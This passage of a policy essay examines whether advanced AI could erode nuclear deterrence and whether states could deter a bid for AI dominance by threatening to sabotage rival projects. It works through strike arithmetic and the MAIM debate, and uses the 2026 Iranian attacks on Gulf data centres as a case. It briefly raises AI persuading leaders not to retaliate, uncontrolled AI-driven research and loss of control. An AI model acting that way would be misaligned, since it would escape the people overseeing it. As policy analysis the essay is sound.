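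Nuclear powers can still fight each other, and Fearon thinks the danger is greatest over issues both sides care about intensely, as they did about Berlin and Cuba and might about Taiwan. But a richer or better-armed state can't simply overpower a nuclear rival. AI would change that only if it made possible either a first strike that destroys or disables the rival's whole nuclear force, or a near-perfect defence against whatever the rival launches.

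### What even a superintelligence couldn't do

Fearon complains that debate becomes pointless if people can assume AI has any power the laws of physics allow, because every threat is then possible and no policy helps. He prefers to look for limits on AI's power.

One limit on what advanced AI could predict is randomness. If a general chooses a route of attack by a private coin toss, no computer can work out the choice before the order is sent. A missile crew can choose its next hiding place in the same way. Another limit is a lack of relevant data. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. An air traffic system is also very complicated, but engineers can run it every day and fix what goes wrong.

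The attacker would have to destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers that may already be in the air, and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same moment. A worried defender can add decoys, further isolate its command systems from outside networks, and authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the objects a defence has to track. Even a flawless missile defence wouldn't stop a bomb that arrives by undersea drone or in a smuggler's truck. Since governments can't keep drugs out, he doubts they could keep out every small nuclear device.

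He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could take control of the minds of leaders and officers, though he thinks nuclear strategy would then be among the lesser problems. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a sceptical essay about the durability of deterrence, considers a milder case, in which AI persuades leaders not to retaliate. Such persuasion might work on an unassisted human, but leaders could have their own AI advisers check the arguments.

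### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 targets and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is only 0.99^100, or about 37%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of targets and the reliability of the attack.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 20 | All of 100 | All of 300 |
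|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 97% |

Against 100 targets, raising the reliability against each target from 99% to 99.9% would turn a probable failure into a probable success. But an attacker would need hundreds of realistic trials to tell the two levels apart, and it can't run even one against the real forces.

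A single surviving submarine can also matter a great deal. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, pointed out in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

The table shows that small nuclear powers are more vulnerable: an attack that would probably fail against 100 targets has an 82% chance of working against 20. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore expects the smaller nuclear states to be the easiest to disarm. It doubts that the United States could disarm China, whose own AI industry would help it keep up. North Korea is a good example of how nuclear weapons protect a weak state today, but it may be among the first states to lose that protection.

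### When one failure disables everything

The 37% figure holds only if each missile survives or is destroyed independently of the others. An attack on the command system could break this condition. Suppose each missile still has a 1% chance of surviving, but all 100 depend on a single network, so that either all survive or none does. The attack then has a 99% chance of complete success. The average number of surviving missiles is still one, because there is a 1% chance that all 100 survive.

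A cyberattack could also help the attacker by delaying retaliation. If the delay were long enough for the attacker to see what it had missed and try again, each target could be attacked twice. With the same 99% reliability each time, the chance of destroying all 100 would rise from 37% to 99%. The second attempt would need fresh information, since a launcher that nobody could find the first time may still be hidden. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers a delay of minutes or hours more realistic than a permanent shutdown of the command system.

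Winter-Levy regards cyberattack as the most plausible way AI might threaten a command system, and the hardest to assess. But nuclear powers try to avoid depending on a single network. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

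An attacker would have trouble testing its malware, because a trial on the real network might look like the start of a war. The malware would also have to stay undetected inside the network until the day of the attack. If the owner found it before then, they might patch the flaw or retaliate.

Correlated failures can also ruin the attacker's plan. If the attacker relies on one AI system to tell launchers from decoys, a single trick that fools the system could hide dozens of launchers at once.

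### Can AI find what states hide?

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim about the limits of AI in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. A disarming strike would require sensor fusion, which means combining readings from radar, sonar, satellites and other sources into a single picture of what is where. As Fearon summarises it, Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that no computer, perhaps not even a quantum computer, could do this well enough, because the information is too incomplete and the problem too complex.

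Matching readings from different sensors is hard because the number of possible pairings grows so quickly. If two sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair the readings. With 20 objects, there are more than two billion billion. Computer scientists have good methods for matching two sets of readings, but for three or more they know of no method that is fast in every case. Decoys make the problem harder by adding false objects to every set.

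Winter-Levy wouldn't go as far as Geist, and there is reason for caution, because a problem that is intractable in the worst case often has approximate solutions that are good enough in practice. Geist's argument is therefore stronger as a case that an attacker couldn't be certain than as a case that it couldn't find most of its targets. Geist also argues that AI will help the side that hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", which makes deception more effective and so helps deterrence to hold.

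Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Winter-Levy describes a search over tens of millions of square miles of ocean, through water that blocks radar almost completely. Low-frequency sound travels far enough to be useful, but the sea is full of other noise and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine sonar with magnetic sensors and satellite images of faint wakes, but a defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

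AI looks more useful against truck-mounted missiles. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine, and militaries have plenty of parade photos that could train software to recognize the launchers. Software that narrowed the search would greatly shrink the area an attacker had to bombard. The defender's best countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy trucks and faster driving, are cheap and don't require advanced AI.

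### Could a lead in AI make the impossible affordable?

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the obstacles to a disarming strike have mostly been financial. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leader in AI could then afford projects that used to be too expensive, while its rival still paid the old prices.

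Pimpale describes using dense constellations of radar satellites to spot submarine wakes and mobile launchers, and lasers in orbit to detect submarines down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Tens of thousands of space-based interceptors would shoot down missiles that survived the first strike. Very accurate, low-yield warheads might reduce the deaths from an attack to tens of thousands, which he thinks would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He acknowledges that wakes are visible only under certain conditions and that the lasers need clear weather.

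His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. A defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop each $1 million missile loses the arms race, but wins it if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000.

The evidence for a tenfold saving is thin. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration together make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free and everything else stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by at least two-thirds. He thinks production could become much less expensive, because components such as the sensors satellites use to find their orientation cost far more than their materials, though companies would still have to build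 and launch the hardware.

Most space-based interceptors are also over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, so *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 to be reasonably sure of destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18. At Pimpale's reduced price, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million. A real intercontinental missile costs much more than his illustrative $1 million, but the comparison still suggests that a tenfold saving may not be enough.

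However, if a strike has already destroyed most of the enemy's missiles, the defence only has to stop the rest. In the earlier example with 100 targets, suppose each target is a single missile and the defence stops nine out of ten of those that survive the strike. The chance that nothing gets through rises from 37% to 90%. But if a submarine survived and released 100 warheads, and the defence had to stop each one separately, even a 99% interception rate would leave a 63% chance that at least one got through.

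### Submarines take a decade to build

States have kept nuclear deterrence intact for about 80 years by countering each other's military advances, partly because technology changed slowly enough for them to adapt. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who are connected with Los Alamos National Laboratory, doubt that this will continue. They describe defence planning as an attempt to keep weapons-building in step with the scientific progress that could defeat those weapons, and they expect AI to speed up only the scientific progress.

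Nuclear forces take a long time to replace or modify. For example, construction of the Columbia-class submarine, which will carry much of the American nuclear force, began in 2020. The first boat is due in 2031, and the Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to existing warheads usually take about ten years.

Jason Pruet, one of the three, carries the example further in *AI and International Security*, a paper for OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). He and his colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress. The technology for finding the twelve planned submarines would be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of the class's life, before the last of them first went to sea. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and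 don't predict when, or whether, it will happen. Faster thinking also doesn't translate directly into scientific progress, since sea trials still take time and some signals may be too weak to detect.

The attacker would also need time to build satellites, drones and interceptors in large numbers, and its rival would probably notice. If a defender's submarines became easier to find, it could respond before it had time to build new ones, perhaps by keeping its existing submarines close to home, behind its own sensors, or by relying more on trucks and decoys. Fearon reports a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different means of retaliation, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed, though they warn that this could provoke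 an arms race.

Winter-Levy notes that better analysis software might suddenly let a state learn much more from the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and that its rivals might not find out. He thinks there would be a dangerous period if AI improved faster than a threatened state could adapt, especially if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. In a partial precedent, the US Navy was at times surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, though never good enough to support a disarming strike. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

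### What a partial success would change

An attack that left the enemy with a few weapons would still end in catastrophe. IAPS thinks a major nuclear power would probably keep dozens of working warheads even against an early superintelligence. Strategists disagree about how much the exact number matters. According to Winter-Levy, most academics who study the subject think it matters little, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long followed the opposing view, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

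If a crisis works like an auction, won by the state that accepts the higher risk of war, damage limitation can matter even if nobody launches a strike. Suppose two states both value an island at 5, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. Each will accept a risk of war of just under 5%. If AI then reduces one state's expected loss to 10, that state will accept a risk of up to 33% and can outbid the other. It still can't safely invade its rival's homeland, but it may prevail more often on lesser issues.

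The same improvement would make crises more dangerous. Suppose a state expects to lose 20 cities if its enemy strikes first, and 18 if it strikes first itself. If it only wants to lose as few cities as possible, it should attack only when it is at least 90% sure that the enemy is about to. If better targeting means it would lose only 2 cities by striking first, a 10% suspicion is enough. The state still gains nothing by attacking in calm times, when it has no such suspicion. But in a crisis, each side knows that the other may be making this calculation, so both have reason to be more suspicious.

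Fearon thinks this mutual fear is a more likely cause of war than a planned attack, although he can't rule out either. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises a similar concern that conventional weapons and other non-nuclear means of paralysing a retaliatory force could also tempt states to strike first in a crisis. The remedies Winter-Levy mentions are faster-moving missile trucks, less communication with crews and giving junior commanders authority to launch. All of these make retaliation more certain but also make an accident more likely.

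A leading state might also avoid testing deterrence directly. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a series of small demands and deniable attacks, none serious enough to justify nuclear war, that together leave a rival unable to resist. It compares this to how an expensive arms race helped exhaust the Soviet Union. But the leader can't know in advance which demand will go too far. Winter-Levy points to the poor record of sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns against nuclear states. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they still can't make it do much against its will.

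### Land, islands and computer networks

Nuclear weapons do little to protect territory that isn't worth a nuclear war, and they do nothing for states that have neither the weapons nor an ally who would use them. In both cases the conventional balance still matters, and Fearon expects AI to favour the defence in conventional war.

He reasons that AI will mainly improve surveillance and targeting, so armies will become better at hitting whatever they can see. Attackers have to cross open ground to take territory, which exposes them more than defenders, who can stay hidden. Drones have already helped to stall Russian advances in Ukraine in this way. AI could make drones more effective and give defenders remotely controlled mines.

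This tendency has exceptions. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region controlled by ethnic Armenians. An attacker with better AI than its opponent might have a similar advantage until the opponent caught up. Fearon is most concerned about Taiwan, where China might use superior targeting to disable American bases and ships in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. American forces there are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He would protect them like nuclear forces, by dispersing and moving them, but that takes time. A lead of only a year or two might be enough to seize an island, and the defender would then have to choose between accepting the loss and starting a war to reverse it.

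If both sides can use cyberattacks to penetrate each other's military networks, neither can be sure that a complicated operation will work, and Fearon thinks this might make both a little more reluctant to begin one. But if only one side has an AI that can find the flaws in its own systems and disable the enemy's communications, that side could have a large advantage on the battlefield for a while. Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic.

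In either case, a government with a clever design still has to build factories, train troops and settle arguments between agencies before the new weapon changes a battle. Fearon therefore suspects that the biggest conventional advantage will go to the state that uses AI to improve its arms industry, and that this may depend more on how well a state is governed than on whether it reaches AGI first.

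### What leaders may believe

The arguments about oceans and interceptors concern what is technically possible. But in Fearon's collection, the editors point out that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could also lead to a preventive attack.

A state considering a first strike needs to be almost sure that it will work, so uncertainty helps to deter one. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have good reason to doubt it, and even a president who believed it might refuse to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. When the United States was the only country with the bomb, it didn't attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders didn't want to start another war or look like aggressors.

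The threatened state needs much less evidence to become alarmed than the leader needs to attack. It can't see what the leader's AI has found, and a small chance of losing its whole deterrent may be enough to make it expand its arsenal or put its missiles on higher alert. Pimpale expects such reactions before anyone has finished building the systems he describes. The threatened state could therefore prepare for an attack that the leader is too uncertain ever to launch.

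Russia has already reacted in this way to missile defence. In 2002 the United States withdrew from a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Fearon thinks Russian worries about the withdrawal and about American defences contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. The United States still has no defence that could stop a full Russian missile attack.

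Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, shows that nuclear threats can also be less frightening than intended. Moscow had long maintained that even a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in *Foreign Affairs*, recounts how Ukraine destroyed some of Russia's strategic bombers with cheap drones anyway. Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons, though the attack had left its missiles and submarines untouched. That fits the auction, since a few bombers weren't worth a nuclear war to Russia, while Ukraine was fighting for its survival. A state with better AI might conclude that it could attack a rival's nuclear forces a little at a time. It would be relying on the rival to see each attack as another Spider's Web rather than the start of a disarming strike.

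## Can states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage?

A state that fears a rival's AI will undermine its nuclear deterrent could threaten to sabotage the project before the rival finishes it. If the rival believes the threat, the state may never have to carry it out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the standoff that results when both sides do this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI.

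### How the standoff would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if the United States began a crash programme to build superintelligence, China would have a reason to stop it whether or not the Americans kept control of the system. The Americans could use a system they controlled to dominate China, and one they lost control of could endanger everybody. An American promise of good behaviour would address only the fear of domination. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even America's allies would fear a loss of control.

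Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They imagine an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if research as a whole sped up only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. A three-month lead could then amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace, so a rival can't assume that a small gap will stay small.

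A worried rival would start with espionage. If that wasn't enough, it could escalate to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally broader hostilities or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They count stealing a model as covert sabotage, which makes sense because theft reduces the lead that worries the rival.

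"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes ways to stop sabotage from escalating into a wider war. Governments would tell each other in advance how their sabotage might escalate, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of an invasion. They would build large data centres away from cities and get better at cyberattacks so that they had less need for missiles. They would keep advanced chips from terrorists and pariah states, which might not respond to threats as a major power would. They would also accept inspections, so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was complying, which would protect trade secrets.

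Deterrence by sabotage also requires AI projects to stay easy to damage. In a 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which kept both vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller instead recommend a more resilient AI industry that could survive an attack.

Keeping projects vulnerable is also in tension with another part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which calls for strong security to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Oscar Delaney of IAPS argues that anyone who favours MAIM should not want AI companies to reach "level 5" security, the highest grade. An intermediate grade might keep terrorists out and let foreign intelligence services in, but only while terrorists remain much worse at hacking than governments, and AI could narrow that gap.

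### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default and that governments should work to preserve it. Delaney treats these claims separately, since a standoff could be likely without being desirable, or vice versa.

As a description of the present, MAIM is partly right. Large AI projects are vulnerable, and the most capable governments could probably damage them. But deterrence also requires a threat that the other side has noticed. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis asks why states haven't already gone beyond restricting exports and threatened or carried out sabotage to stop AI progress. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and the essay gives his views rather than the institute's.) One explanation, from Michael Mazarr of RAND in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,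 is that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think this way yet. American officials assume they are ahead and will stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition. The CNAS advice to rehearse an intervention against a Chinese programme shows that some American analysts have started to consider one.

As a forecast, MAIM depends on three things happening in turn, and IAPS published Delaney's odds for each. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack American projects and delay them by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

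These are one researcher's judgements. Delaney recognises that the prospect of attack might lead Washington not to race, but his 60% covers only attacks that take place. It leaves out the best case for deterrence, in which the United States never makes the bid and China never attacks, so it could understate the chance that threats alone slow the race. However, it doesn't measure how long the standoff would last, and he thinks a state might still try to escape from it in secret.

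### What a rival can see

A government that threatens to respond to a bid for dominance has to be able to recognise one. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either Washington or Beijing could do this reliably. He argues that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but that progress may come from new algorithms, new model designs, or ways to learn more from the same data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and hardware than its American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

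States could raise false alarms or miss real advances. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. They might also miss a new kind of model that put China far ahead.

False alarms could outnumber correct ones even if intelligence agencies are usually right. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a secret bid for dominance, and that agencies raise the alarm in 90% of years with a bid and 10% of years without one. Over 1,000 years there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third of alarms would be correct.

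A government might attack anyway. If ignoring a real bid would be more than about 2.1 times as bad for it as attacking a harmless project, attacking is the better choice on this evidence, provided the attack works. A government that expects permanent subjugation could easily conclude that ignoring a real bid is that much worse, unless it thinks a mistaken attack might start a nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They have a point, since frightened states may attack even if nobody has proposed a doctrine. They add that MAIM gives states a reason to accept inspections, which would reduce the errors. If inspections cut the false alarm rate in the example from one in ten to one in a hundred, about 83% of alarms would be correct. But those inspections don't exist yet, so a government that adopts MAIM now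 commits itself to acting on the kind of evidence Arnold describes.

Spying is a poor substitute for inspection, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the rival's work too. Arnold expects each side to respond with secrecy and disinformation. A state that fears sabotage has a motive to look further behind than it is, whereas in most disputes states have a motive to exaggerate their strength.

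Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks first because it expects the other to. The incentive to strike first looks weaker here than in a nuclear standoff, because destroying a rival's data centres doesn't remove the missiles or hackers it could use for sabotage in return.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja name a specific trigger for sabotage: a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI without human direction. Abecassis thinks this trigger comes very late. By then the rival would already have systems that could do the research, and little would separate acceptable use from a decisive advantage.

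It would also be hard to tell when a state had crossed the line, because there may be no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. AI already helps researchers, and its share of their work can rise gradually, without any month of research looking very different from the one before. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing problem".

As a rough calculation, if AI instantly did half of all research work, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. If automation rose steadily, most of the speedup could therefore come near the end, just before the line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose.

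Moving the line back causes other difficulties. Abecassis points out that a model's builders can't reliably predict what it will be able to do, and that they can extend its abilities after main training. A model designed to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, so it would be difficult to forbid the dangerous ability without also restricting ordinary progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never required exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Similarly, Delaney notes that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew its jets would never be shot down. Talks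 between governments could make the limits more precise, and early acts of sabotage could show where they are.

This answers the claim that a vague line can't deter anyone. It is less helpful to a state that wants to avoid sabotage but doesn't know which of its ordinary projects look threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" wouldn't work.

Abecassis finds a circularity here too. States need inspections to see whether a rival has crossed the line, but the threat that would persuade the rival to accept inspections depends on already being able to see this. He suggests that states could escape the circularity by making threats unrelated to AI, but this would look like blackmail. He prefers a much earlier line, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Factories and data centres are visible from outside, so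 this would avoid much of the circularity, but it would also delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier lines, but expect to add them once better inspections are in place.

### Time to respond

Even a clear line is useless if a rival can cross it and reach superintelligence before anyone responds. Suppose intelligence agencies need two months to recognise a recursion and leaders need another month to decide what to do. If the recursion takes a year, nine months remain for sabotage, but if it takes ten weeks, it finishes before leaders have decided. Abecassis thinks a recursion might well be too fast for states to respond. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days.

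Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months or years. That would usually leave enough time for sabotage, but nobody has seen a recursion happen, so the projections are untested. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to be on firmer ground against critics who doubt that one will happen at all, when they argue that a state can't base its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about their own plans.

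Mazarr doubts that AI will leap ahead suddenly. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make the products. If he is right, rival countries would have plenty of time to respond but much less reason to, because no single step would give one country control over the others.

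MAIM therefore suits only some speeds of AI progress. Delaney notes that a very fast takeoff would catch China unprepared, and a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. If the takeoff lasted months to years, China would have a reason to act and time to do it. That time would still be limited. In an earlier RAND critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr pointed out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack. A state that planned to rely on sabotage would therefore be under pressure to strike early, when the evidence was weakest.

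### Delay or defeat

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and very hard to protect. No defence can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building above ground and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years.

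Abecassis accepts that sabotage would do damage but expects the victim to recover. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI hardware is spread across many sites and owners, so an attacker would struggle to reach all of it before somebody noticed.

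Abecassis has also taken part in exercises in which teams play the two governments. The teams often sabotage each other's AI projects covertly, and both projects continue more slowly. He calls this a limited sample, but he hasn't seen an exercise in which AI development halted, even after physical strikes. Of the possible attacks Delaney lists, the only one he expects to delay AI development by years is a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics of every kind.

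Whether delay is enough depends on what the racing state hopes to win. Suppose that winning would be worth 100 more to it than holding back, and that the programme costs 10. If sabotage stops the programme with probability s, racing pays as long as

(1 − s) × 100 > 10,

which means that sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter. If it is less reliable, the saboteur has to add some other punishment. The table assumes that the punishment falls only if the programme fails, since a state that won could presumably fend it off.

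| Chance that sabotage stops the programme | Extra punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 90% | none |
| 75% | 20 |
| 50% | 80 |
| 25% | 260 |

Abecassis makes the same point without numbers. If sabotage can't make failure nearly certain, MAIM has to rely on threats against cities, armies or the economy, which are much more likely to lead to war. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that neither side would gain by changing alone. In this example, restraint can be an equilibrium, but only if sabotage is very reliable or the added punishment is severe.

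Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that is determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If its rivals concentrated their threats on a recursion, it might choose a less dangerous method. And if it fortified its projects and refused to talk, its rivals would at least learn its intentions.

Delay can also help by shrinking the American lead, which is what frightens China. The calculation leaves this out. If the United States leads by eight months and sabotage delays it by six, China is only two months behind. But the exercises suggest that the United States would sabotage China as well, and if each side delayed the other by six months, the lead would still be eight months.

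### Data centres under fire in the Gulf

In early March 2026, days after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Iran attacked Amazon data centres. According to Newsmax's *Iran Hits Amazon's Gulf Data Centers, Targeting US Tech* (2026), Amazon said that drones hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain and put them out of service. Banks and the operators of payment systems, phone services and apps across the region reported failures. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* reports that, according to Amazon, the drone in Bahrain came down near the site, not on it.

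Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes* cites a *Financial Times* report that a later Iranian attack damaged Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain, where the interior ministry reported a fire at a company's premises. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened a long list of American technology companies and said they were targeting data centres that supported enemy military and intelligence work.

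The evidence for missile strikes is weaker. On 21 July the Guards announced that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, but CNBC could not verify this (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). In September Iran's state broadcaster published Press TV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), which says, citing another report, that Amazon admitted this. Iran has an obvious interest in the claim being believed.

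The drone attacks alone support part of the case for MAIM. Large commercial data centres are hard to hide and protect, and an attacker can disable them without advanced weapons. Amazon spreads its services over several sites so one can take over if another fails, but Daily Pakistan reports that experts warn this works less well when an enemy repeatedly hits sites close together.

Other details fit the critics' arguments better. After a later disruption in Bahrain, customers moved their work to Amazon data centres elsewhere. A company training a very large AI system might find it harder to move, because training needs an enormous number of chips working together, but it could keep copies of its models in other places. The attacks also interrupted banking for people with no part in the war, which illustrates why Hendrycks and colleagues want to separate dangerous projects from everyday services.

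Nothing in these reports suggests that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Iranian media called the July attack retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power station under construction. Iran was already at war and hit sites in two smaller neighbouring countries, which is a very different decision from attacking a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia in peacetime.

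### Threatening a nuclear power

The United States and China could each respond to sabotage with something worse. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest weakness in the threat of sabotage. They cite the 2018 nuclear policy review, in which the United States warned that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same sort of warning to show that vague threats can work. But if a vague nuclear threat has protected the power grid, another could protect data centres, and China might decide that sabotage is too risky.

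Physical attacks would be riskier still. Delaney notes that China's longest-range missiles don't seem able to carry out a strike that the United States could recognize as non-nuclear, so the United States might respond before it knew what kind of strike it was. Mazarr says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That number may be too high if only a few sites can train the most advanced systems, and Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on cyberattacks. But if cyberattacks only cause delay, the attacks a state would be most willing to carry out are less of a deterrent.

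The auction model of a nuclear crisis, in which the side willing to accept more risk prevails, partly supports MAIM. Suppose, as before, that each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If China values its independence at 50 and the United States values supremacy at 20, China will accept a risk of war of up to 33% and the United States only 17%. Delaney also doubts that the American public cares much about achieving dominance. China's advantage disappears if Washington believes that its own survival depends on achieving dominance first.

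Rehman and colleagues describe threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think the coercive state is the one seeking total dominance, and that disrupting its project is self-defence. Most governments would probably disagree today, because training AI is a normal business and bombing a data centre is an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as the danger becomes clearer, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may well change, but it would have to do so before the bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to deter.

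A related dispute concerns attribution. Wildeford and Delaney list several features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks, including certainty about who attacked and confidence that retaliation will succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM involves no retaliation, because a state disrupts a dangerous project before it is finished, and that the risk of disruption can deter whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. This argument holds for the threat that a project will fail. But they also want small acts of sabotage to serve as warnings, which requires the target to know who is warning it. If China sabotages a training run and the failure looks like a software fault, the project's owner learns nothing about what China will tolerate.

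In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja cited American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a real example of this kind of prevention. Within six months, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so it should have been easier to coerce than China or the United States.

### What a state gains by holding back

A threat works only if the threatened state is better off complying than refusing. Rehman and colleagues argue that MAIM fails this test. A state that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses the project, which is about what it would have lost to sabotage.

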